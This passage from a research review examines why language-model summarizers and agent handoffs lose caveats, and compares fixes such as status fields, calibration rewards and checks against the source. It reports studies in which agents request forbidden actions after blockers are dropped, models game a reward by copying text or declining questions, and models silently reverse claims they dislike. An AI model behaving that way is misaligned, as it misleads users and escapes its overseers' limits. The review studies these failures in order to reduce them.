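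A record can also preserve uncertainty without showing which claim it applies to. The survey *Uncertainty Propagation in LLM-Based Systems* (2026) describes this risk in systems that store uncertainty as part of a larger structure. If a record contains three claims and one confidence score of 0.6, the next agent can't tell which claim is the weak one. Shi and colleagues found that scores and short descriptions do lose information. Like Yona and colleagues, they treated disagreement among a model's repeated answers as a sign of doubt, but they used a very small model that could search the web. A second program then tried to detect the uncertainty from what the model passed on. It did best with the model's internal activity, and worse with a score, a written description, or the answer alone.

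An early test of a different design had a similar problem. In *Trustworthy LLM-Mediated Communication*, Rafi, Krishnamurthy and Balu (2025) had one agent interview a paper's author, a second turn the interview into a structured record, and a third answer readers' questions from the record. The format didn't properly separate stated facts from inferences and uncertain claims, and the third agent presented them all with equal confidence. When the same interview was turned into a record ten times, seven of the ten records included a limitation the author had mentioned. The format was the same each time, so it can't explain why the other three left the limitation out. The test covered only five papers, and the researchers call their findings preliminary.

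### Why errors get harder to see

Agents in a chain usually calculate, interpret or edit what they receive, and the result may no longer contain the statement that needed a caveat. Singh and Pawar (2026) measured this with false numbers in *The Hallucination Snowball*. Their chain had a researcher, an analyst, a writer and a reviewer, and each agent saw only the previous one's text. After the first step, Singh and Pawar changed 346 figures taken from company filings. In their example, costs of $63.1 billion become $71.2 billion. The analyst calculates an 8.3% increase from the false figure, the writer describes "significant cost headwinds", and the reviewer approves the report because it is consistent.

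GPT-4o, working without the filings, flagged 72.0% of the false figures in the researcher's text and 50.9% in the final report. More than half of the drop came at the first handoff, when the analyst turned the figures into calculations. The experiment didn't include hedges, but a hedge on a figure could be lost in the same way. If the researcher had written that the costs were provisional, the 8.3% the analyst calculated from them would be provisional too, and the analyst would have to say so.

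Checking the figures after every agent reduced the share of false figures in the final report to 16.2%, compared with 60.7% with no checks and 58.4% with one check at the end. Singh and Pawar conclude that when a system checks matters more than whether it checks. Their comparison exaggerates this, because the check at the end could only detect errors, with no later agent to correct them. The checks also compared each figure with reference data, so they had access to the source, which the agents lacked.

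Repeating the check added very little. The first check caught 75.4% of the false figures, and all three together caught 76.9%. If the checks had been independent, their separate success rates would have given a total of about 89%. The later checks couldn't detect most of the false figures that the first one missed.

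## Which fixes follow from each explanation?

Fixes can also help test the explanations. If a longer word limit brings caveats back, lack of space probably contributed to the loss. We learn less about the cause if retraining brings them back, because new training can override a habit whether it came from preference training, newspapers or anything else.

Under the earlier rule, a summarizer drops a caveat when *u* − *p* < λ*c*, so a fix can change any of these four terms. A higher word limit lowers λ, the value of each word of space, and shorter wording lowers *c*, the number of words in the caveat. A different reward can lower *p*, the penalty for sounding unsure. Instructions can raise *u*, how useful the model considers the caveat, which may be how Kim's placement rule and the prompts to preserve certainty worked.

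### More room for caveats

Raising the word limit is the simplest fix, and it should be enough if models drop caveats because of length limits. But longer text takes more time to read, and a model may use the extra words to report more findings instead of adding caveats to the existing ones.

Reserving words for caveats would prevent findings from taking up their space. A 100-word summary might have 80 words for findings and up to 20 for caveats from the source. This would also test the length explanation better than a longer limit would. If the source lists several limitations and the model leaves the 20 words unused, a shortage of space can't be the reason. No published experiment appears to have tried this.

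Neither fix helps when a caveat has negative value, as in the preference column of the eight-word example.

Shorter caveats take readers less time than longer summaries. The earlier 18-word sentence about the missing placebo group and the dropouts can be cut to six words without losing either fact: "no placebo group; 25% dropped out". Replacing the sentence with a "may" would save more words, but readers would no longer know what was wrong with the trial. If models keep the six-word version much more often than the 18-word one, length is part of the problem.

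Short hedges are also imprecise. Liu and Cohan measured whether models rank their hedges in the same order of confidence across tasks, where a score of 1 means the order never changes. Qwen3-32B scored 0.88, but only 0.27 with unhedged sentences excluded, so most of its consistency came from the difference between hedging and not hedging. The study concerned models' doubts about their own answers, but it suggests that readers can learn from a one-word hedge that doubt exists, but not reliably how much.

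### A separate field for status

A status field can be very short, and it doesn't have to take space from the findings. Sun and colleagues tested four fields for agents' handoffs: whether the work must stop, which condition is unmet, who can resolve it, and what to do in the meantime. They gave each of 64 handoffs, most of them damaged, to two setups of the receiving agent. The agent requested a forbidden action in 85.2% of runs without repairs and in none with all four fields restored.

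The stop-work label had the largest effect. In a related test, adding this label alone cut forbidden actions from 81.2% to zero, while adding only the unmet condition cut them to 73.4%. So the agents needed to be told that the missing approval meant they had to stop, and a short label was enough to do this.

The result partly reflects the agents' instructions, which were to stop at an explicit blocker and proceed despite an ordinary caveat. Sun and colleagues also inserted the correct fields themselves, so the result shows what accurate fields can do but not whether a model would fill them in accurately. When models compressed handoffs while keeping the fields, 27.8% of the blockers still lost their force, although no forbidden actions followed. In the simulated company described earlier, adding fields to the customer record didn't reduce false emails.

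A field could also record uncertainty. Shi and colleagues found that attaching an uncertainty signal to a handoff made the receiving models less overconfident in every case they tested. They consider a single confidence score only a partial fix, because it doesn't show whether the search was incomplete, the evidence conflicted or the request was ambiguous, and each problem calls for a different response.

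#### Why a compulsory field can fill with boilerplate

Suppose the software rejects any summary with an empty caveat field. A model trained to prefer assertive answers then has to fill the field, and it will write the caveat that least weakens its summary. That might be "More research is needed", which doesn't weaken any particular claim and tells the reader nothing about the trial.

Pham, Vu and colleagues (2026) report a similar result in *Copying Is Not Grounding*. They trained models to answer questions from supplied passages and rewarded the share of sentences that the passages supported. On one set of questions, Qwen3.5-9B went from copying 39% of its text to copying 73%, and its average answer shrank from 74 words to 14. A penalty for copying reduced it, but the model then declined 64.5% of the questions, and two thirds of its sentences were empty ones like "The song was released."

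Their remedy was to score each sentence separately. A sentence earned credit only if the model wrote it itself, the passages supported it, and it said more than the question implied. Across four models and five sets of questions, this scoring typically cut the error rate in the models' own sentences by 38% and increased the number of supported sentences by 46%.

Researchers could check caveats in a similar way, by comparing each one with the source and with several unrelated papers, and giving no credit to a caveat that fits them all equally well. This check would reject "more research is needed" but usually accept "a quarter of the participants dropped out." It would require extra model calls, and it could wrongly reject a real limitation that many papers share, such as a small sample.

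### Rewarding calibrated confidence

If training is the cause, the natural fix is to change what training rewards. The best-developed methods reward a model for stating how confident it is in its answers. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (Damani, Puri and colleagues, 2025) presents one such method for reasoning models, called RLCR (reinforcement learning with calibration rewards).

The usual reward for checked answers is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. A lucky guess earns as much as a well-founded answer, and admitting doubt earns nothing. In RLCR, the model reasons about the question, writes an answer, considers what might be wrong with it, and then states a confidence *q* between 0 and 1. A program checks the answer and sets *a* to 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. The reward is

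*a* − (*q* − *a*)²

The first term of the reward favors correct answers. The second, called the Brier score, subtracts the squared gap between the stated confidence and the result. Training then makes a response more likely if it received a higher reward than the model's other attempts at the same question.

Suppose a claim has a 60% chance of being right. If the model states a confidence of 1.0, the penalty is 0 when the claim is right and 1 when it is wrong, an average of 0.40. If the model states 0.6, the penalty is 0.16 when the claim is right and 0.36 when it is wrong, an average of 0.24. In general, for a claim that is right with probability *p*, the average penalty is

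*p*(1 − *q*)² + (1 − *p*)*q*² = (*q* − *p*)² + *p*(1 − *p*)

(Here *p* is a probability, not the penalty for sounding unsure.) The model controls only the first term on the right, which is zero when *q* = *p*, so it does best by stating its true chance of being correct.

Because the reward includes a correctness term, the model does best by giving the answer most likely to be right. With the best choice of *q*, the average reward is *p* − *p*(1 − *p*) = *p*², which is 0.36 for the 60% claim and zero for a deliberate mistake. Without the correctness term, a model could avoid the penalty by giving an answer that is certainly wrong and stating zero confidence.

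#### What RLCR achieved

Damani and colleagues trained a small base model, Qwen2.5-7B, on questions that require combining facts from several paragraphs. They removed one or both of the necessary paragraphs from two thirds of the examples, so that the model would often have good reason for doubt. They then tested it on similar questions and on six other sets. Calibration error is in percentage points:

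| Training | Accuracy, similar questions | Calibration error, similar questions | Accuracy, other sets | Calibration error, other sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 39.7% | 53 | 53.3% | 40 |
| Correctness only | 63.0% | 37 | 53.9% | 46 |
| Correctness only, with a separate confidence model | 63.0% | 7 | 53.9% | 24 |
| RLCR | 62.1% | 3 | 56.2% | 21 |

RLCR nearly eliminated the calibration error on similar questions with almost no loss of accuracy. In a separate run on mathematics, the error was 10 points with RLCR and 26 with the ordinary reward. But the error on unfamiliar questions was still large, at 21 points, and the model sometimes assigned high confidence to contradictory answers.

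Damani and colleagues write that ordinary reinforcement learning hurts calibration, but in these results it did so only on unfamiliar questions, where calibration error rose from 40 points to 46. On questions similar to the training questions, the error fell from 53 to 37, probably because the model became more accurate.

Most of the benefit came from the reward. Asking the model trained only on correctness to analyze its uncertainty lowered its error from 37 points to 34, while the RLCR model had an error of 9 points even without the analysis. The analysis also lengthened RLCR responses from an average of 113 tokens to 249.

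The base model had not been through preference training, but it was already overconfident when it stated a number. Preference training is therefore not the only source of overconfidence, although stating a number is a different task from keeping a hedge.

### The logarithmic score

The logarithmic score also penalizes misplaced confidence. In *Rewarding Doubt*, Bani-Harouni, Pellegrini and colleagues (2025) used a reward of ln *q* for a right answer and ln(1 − *q*) for a wrong one. This reward is also highest on average when the stated confidence equals the chance of being right, but it punishes false certainty much more harshly. For the 60% claim, the average penalty is 0.67 for stating 0.6, 1.85 for stating 0.99, and infinite for stating 1.0. The researchers therefore kept the confidence slightly away from 0 and 1 when computing the reward.

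The logarithmic score can reward deliberate mistakes if a model learns its answers and its confidence together. Even with an extra point for correctness, the 60% claim earns at best 0.6 − 0.67 = −0.07 on average, while a deliberately wrong answer with zero confidence earns about 0. With this reward, the model does better by being wrong on purpose whenever its best answer has less than about a 65% chance of being right. In *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration*, Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026) showed that this can happen on realistic questions and proved that RLCR's reward gives no incentive for it.

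Bani-Harouni and colleagues avoided the problem by keeping the answer fixed and training only the confidence that followed it. On trivia questions, a Llama 3 8B model's calibration error fell from 35 points to 2, while its accuracy stayed at 63%. The model had already been trained to follow instructions, so overconfidence can be corrected in a finished model. Each training run took seven days on a single graphics processor, which is little computing for a developer, but someone who can use a model only through a chat window can't train it at all.

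### From scores to hedges

*Reinforcement Learning with Metacognitive Feedback Elicits Faithful Uncertainty Expression in LLMs* describes RLMF, a two-stage method with a step that trains the model to write "may" or "probably". Neither of the other two methods has this step.

In the first stage, the model puts a confidence score after each sentence of its answer. The researchers estimate its actual confidence from repeated answers, as Yona and colleagues did, and reward scores close to that estimate. The model also predicts how well its scores will match. If a response has better-than-average scores and the prediction is accurate, training reinforces the response up to twice as strongly. The reward also includes correctness, so that the model doesn't get worse at answering.

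In the second stage, another language model receives the answer, the scores and a list of suitable hedges for each score. It rewrites the answer with hedges in place of numbers. Developers can change the hedges for a different audience without repeating the first stage.

On a scale where 1 means that expressed confidence matches the model's consistency, RLMF raised Llama 3.1 8B from 0.60 to 0.84 when it expressed confidence in numbers and to 0.82 when it used hedges. Qwen3 8B rose from 0.54 to 0.83 with either. With the same rewards but no bonus for accurate self-prediction, Llama reached 0.77 and Qwen 0.51. People also strongly preferred RLMF's wording to that of an earlier imitation-based method, which kept repeating the same hedges.

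The second stage may be the most useful part for summaries. Models tend to inflate certainty when they rewrite text, but this stage is a rewriting task and lost very little of the match. A model can evidently choose suitable hedges when it has an explicit confidence level for each sentence.

### The model's certainty or the source's?

These methods all match a model's stated confidence to its own accuracy or consistency, but a summary should keep the source's level of certainty even where the model's own confidence differs.

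Better calibration could make a model's summaries less faithful. Suppose a paper reports that a drug "may reduce" relapse, and the model has learned from later trials that it almost certainly does. A model trained to express its own confidence would write "reduces", perhaps correctly, but a faithful summary of the paper would still say "may reduce". The same conflict arises when a paper states a result firmly and the model has good reason to doubt it.

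Models do change claims that they have learned to reject. For *Emergent Unfaithfulness*, Zahraei, Singh and colleagues (2026) wrote 940 pairs of documents that were identical except for the central claim. One version stated something the models would accept, the other stated its opposite, and both presented the claim as the conclusion of a large study. The models then summarized the documents. A summary counted as faithful if it reported the claim as written, even with a separate disclaimer, but not if it weakened "confirmed" to "claims".

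All 22 model versions summarized acceptable claims more faithfully than unwelcome ones, by margins of 3.8 to 32.3 percentage points. For the largest Tulu 3 model, an openly documented model from the Allen Institute for AI, the gap was 4.2 points after imitation training and 31.2 after preference training. On misinformation and social bias, the share of unwelcome claims it reported faithfully fell from 90.9% to 36.3%. In nearly half of these summaries, it reported the opposite of what the source said without indicating the change. Prompts designed to prevent this didn't solve the problem.

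This is some of the best evidence that preference training can make summaries less faithful, but it doesn't show that the training removes caveats. The documents made firm claims, and a change in either direction counted as a failure. The preferred answers may also have taught the model to avoid repeating harmful claims, which is different from avoiding doubt. The result doesn't contradict Belem and colleagues' finding that models' beliefs had little to do with changes in certainty, because their study used real research findings, which models have less reason to reject than deliberate falsehoods.

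A separate note can resolve the conflict. For example, "The paper reports that the drug may reduce relapse. Later trials found that it does" gives the reader both the source's level of certainty and the model's knowledge. The note has to be true, and it makes the text one sentence longer.

### Training on the source's certainty

The direct fix would be to reward a model for matching the certainty of each claim in its source. Belem and colleagues propose both this and generating several rewrites, then rejecting those that change the certainty, but they tested neither method. No published study appears to report results for either, although several have built some of the necessary components.

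*TrueBrief* (2026) offers the closest recipe for a training fix. It uses preference training to make summaries more faithful. The preferred summary has no invented content, and the rejected ones contain errors that the researchers added on purpose. The same method could use one rejected summary that changes "may reduce" to "reduces" and another that changes "reduces" to "may reduce". Including both would keep the model from learning to hedge everything. Such examples are easy to produce, since Belem and colleagues already had models write sentences with raised and lowered certainty when choosing a judge.

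A reward model for this purpose would have to separate whether a sentence is faithful to its source from whether it is true. *From Faithfulness to Correctness* (2025) labels each sentence on both, and its instructions recognize that a sentence can be faithful to a mistaken source. However, they also count reasonable inferences and sentences without substance as faithful, so a judge following them might accept "reduces" as a reasonable inference from "may reduce", and would accept boilerplate.

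Developers could also adapt the second stage of RLMF by taking confidence levels from the source, instead of asking the model how confident it is, and then choosing hedges to match. *Modeling Clinical Uncertainty in Radiology Reports* (2025) already converts radiologists' hedging phrases into probabilities. Combining the two methods would require no new training of the summarizer and would help identify why caveats are lost. If models kept the source's certainty when they received it as a number, but not when they had to read it from the text, the main problem would be extracting the certainty, not expressing it.

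Reranking, which means generating several versions and keeping the best, works for other kinds of error. In *Enhancing Factuality through Consensus and Consistency in Summarization Using Minimum Bayes Risk* (2026), choosing summaries with one measure of factual consistency raised their score on another measure from 45.7 to 64.7. With a different way of generating the candidates, the score rose only from 55.8 to 58.6. Reranking can't help much when all the candidates share the same fault.

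The same limit would apply to certainty. About 40% of rewrites changed a sentence's certainty even when the model was prompted to preserve it. If each attempt failed independently, all five rewrites would be bad for only 1% of sentences. But some sentences probably go wrong nearly every time, so the real figure would be higher. Researchers would also need a different judge to score the winners, because the judge that selected them would naturally score them well.

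As with other retraining, success wouldn't show why the model had dropped caveats. The test proposed earlier, which uses Fein and colleagues' corrected reward model, would be a better check on the preference explanation because it changes only the suspected penalty.

### What too many hedges cost

A model that hedges everything never drops a hedge, but its summaries are not faithful, because readers can't tell which findings were hedged in the source. Suppose 30 of 100 findings were. If the model hedges all 100, a finding with "may" in the summary has a 30% chance of being hedged in the source, the same as a finding picked at random. If the model instead keeps 27 of the 30 hedges and wrongly adds seven, the chance is 79%.

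Unnecessary hedges waste readers' time. In the trivia experiment by Zhou and colleagues, people looked up hedged answers about 90% of the time. If people did the same with these findings, they would check about 90 sources in the first case and 31 in the second. More likely, they would soon stop checking and ignore even the hedges that mattered. A needless hedge can also do direct harm, for example if a firm diagnosis of pneumonia becomes "possible pneumonia" and a doctor delays treatment.

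Bani-Harouni and colleagues point out that a model can look well calibrated by always stating moderate confidence. If it is right 63% of the time and always says 63%, it has no calibration error, but its scores don't help anyone find the wrong answers. The researchers therefore also measured how often the model gave a right answer higher confidence than a wrong one. On trivia questions, their training raised this rate from 59% to 86%; chance is 50%. A test of summaries should similarly check whether hedged and firm claims remain distinguishable.

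Some evaluation methods would reward over-hedging. *Cross-Lingual LLM-Judge Transfer via Evaluation Decomposition* (2026) has six questions for comparing a summary's certainty with its source. Four are about overstatement, such as a missing "may" or a hypothesis stated as fact. Only the question about the accuracy of probabilities and likelihoods would clearly detect an added hedge. A model trained on the total score could therefore do well by hedging more.

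Developers may still want to penalize overstatement more than understatement, especially in medicine. Tan and colleagues designed rewards that do this for stated confidence. A model still gets the highest expected reward by stating the true probability, so it doesn't gain by constantly hedging, but a small error towards doubt is penalized less than an equal error towards certainty. In their experiments, models trained with these rewards tended to err towards doubt, as intended.

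### Checking the output against the source

Checking the finished text can restore caveats whatever made the model drop them, because it removes the option of stating a claim without its hedge. In the eight-word example, if a checker rejects "Drug reduces relapse", the writer has to choose between "Drug may reduce relapse" and leaving the claim out. The hedged claim is worth 8 points with the numbers for the preference explanation (10 for the claim minus 2 for the hedge) and 12 with those for the compression explanation, so the writer keeps the hedge in both cases. The writer would drop both the claim and the hedge only if the penalty for the hedge were larger than the value of the claim.

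The check should start from the source. A checker that goes through the summary sentence by sentence can catch a dropped "may", but not an omitted sentence about the lack of a placebo group. The checker first has to list the source's important claims and their caveats, then look for those claims in the summary. If a claim appears without its caveat, the writer tries again.

Checking requires more model calls, and the checker makes mistakes. An early version of the judge that Belem and colleagues built often reported differences between sentences meant to match, and a strict checker with that fault would reject many good summaries. Rejecting only clear changes in certainty might help. The failures that remained after the repair in the simulated company showed that a check also needs access to reliable information.

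If the source isn't available, the receiving agent can at least check for missing permission before acting. When Sun and colleagues told the agent to make this check, forbidden actions fell from 85.2% to 1.6%, although 95.3% of the handoffs still failed to preserve the blocker. The check protects against a bad action by that agent, but it doesn't correct the record passed to the next one.

A check that rejects drafts with missing caveats works under either explanation, so we can't tell from its success which one is right. We may be able to tell from the drafts it rejects. If most of them are close to the word limit, space is probably the main problem. If drafts with plenty of room to spare lose their caveats just as often, a trained preference for assertive answers is more likely.

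| Fix | Assumed cause | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|
| Longer word limit | Compression | Every 120-word paragraph in Kim's test had a qualification, but the task also changed |
| Reserved words or shorter caveats | Compression | No direct test found |
| Separate status field | Compression or a restrictive format | Correct fields ended forbidden actions in tests by Sun and colleagues; extra fields didn't help in the simulated company |
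| Rewards for calibrated confidence | Training | Large gains for models' own answers; no tests on summaries found |
| Reward model without the hedging penalty | Preference training | The penalty nearly disappeared; nobody has trained a language model with it |
| Training or reranking for the source's certainty | Any learned habit | Proposed by Belem and colleagues; no results found |
| Checking against the source | Works under either explanation | Caught most false figures in an agent chain; little evidence for hedges |
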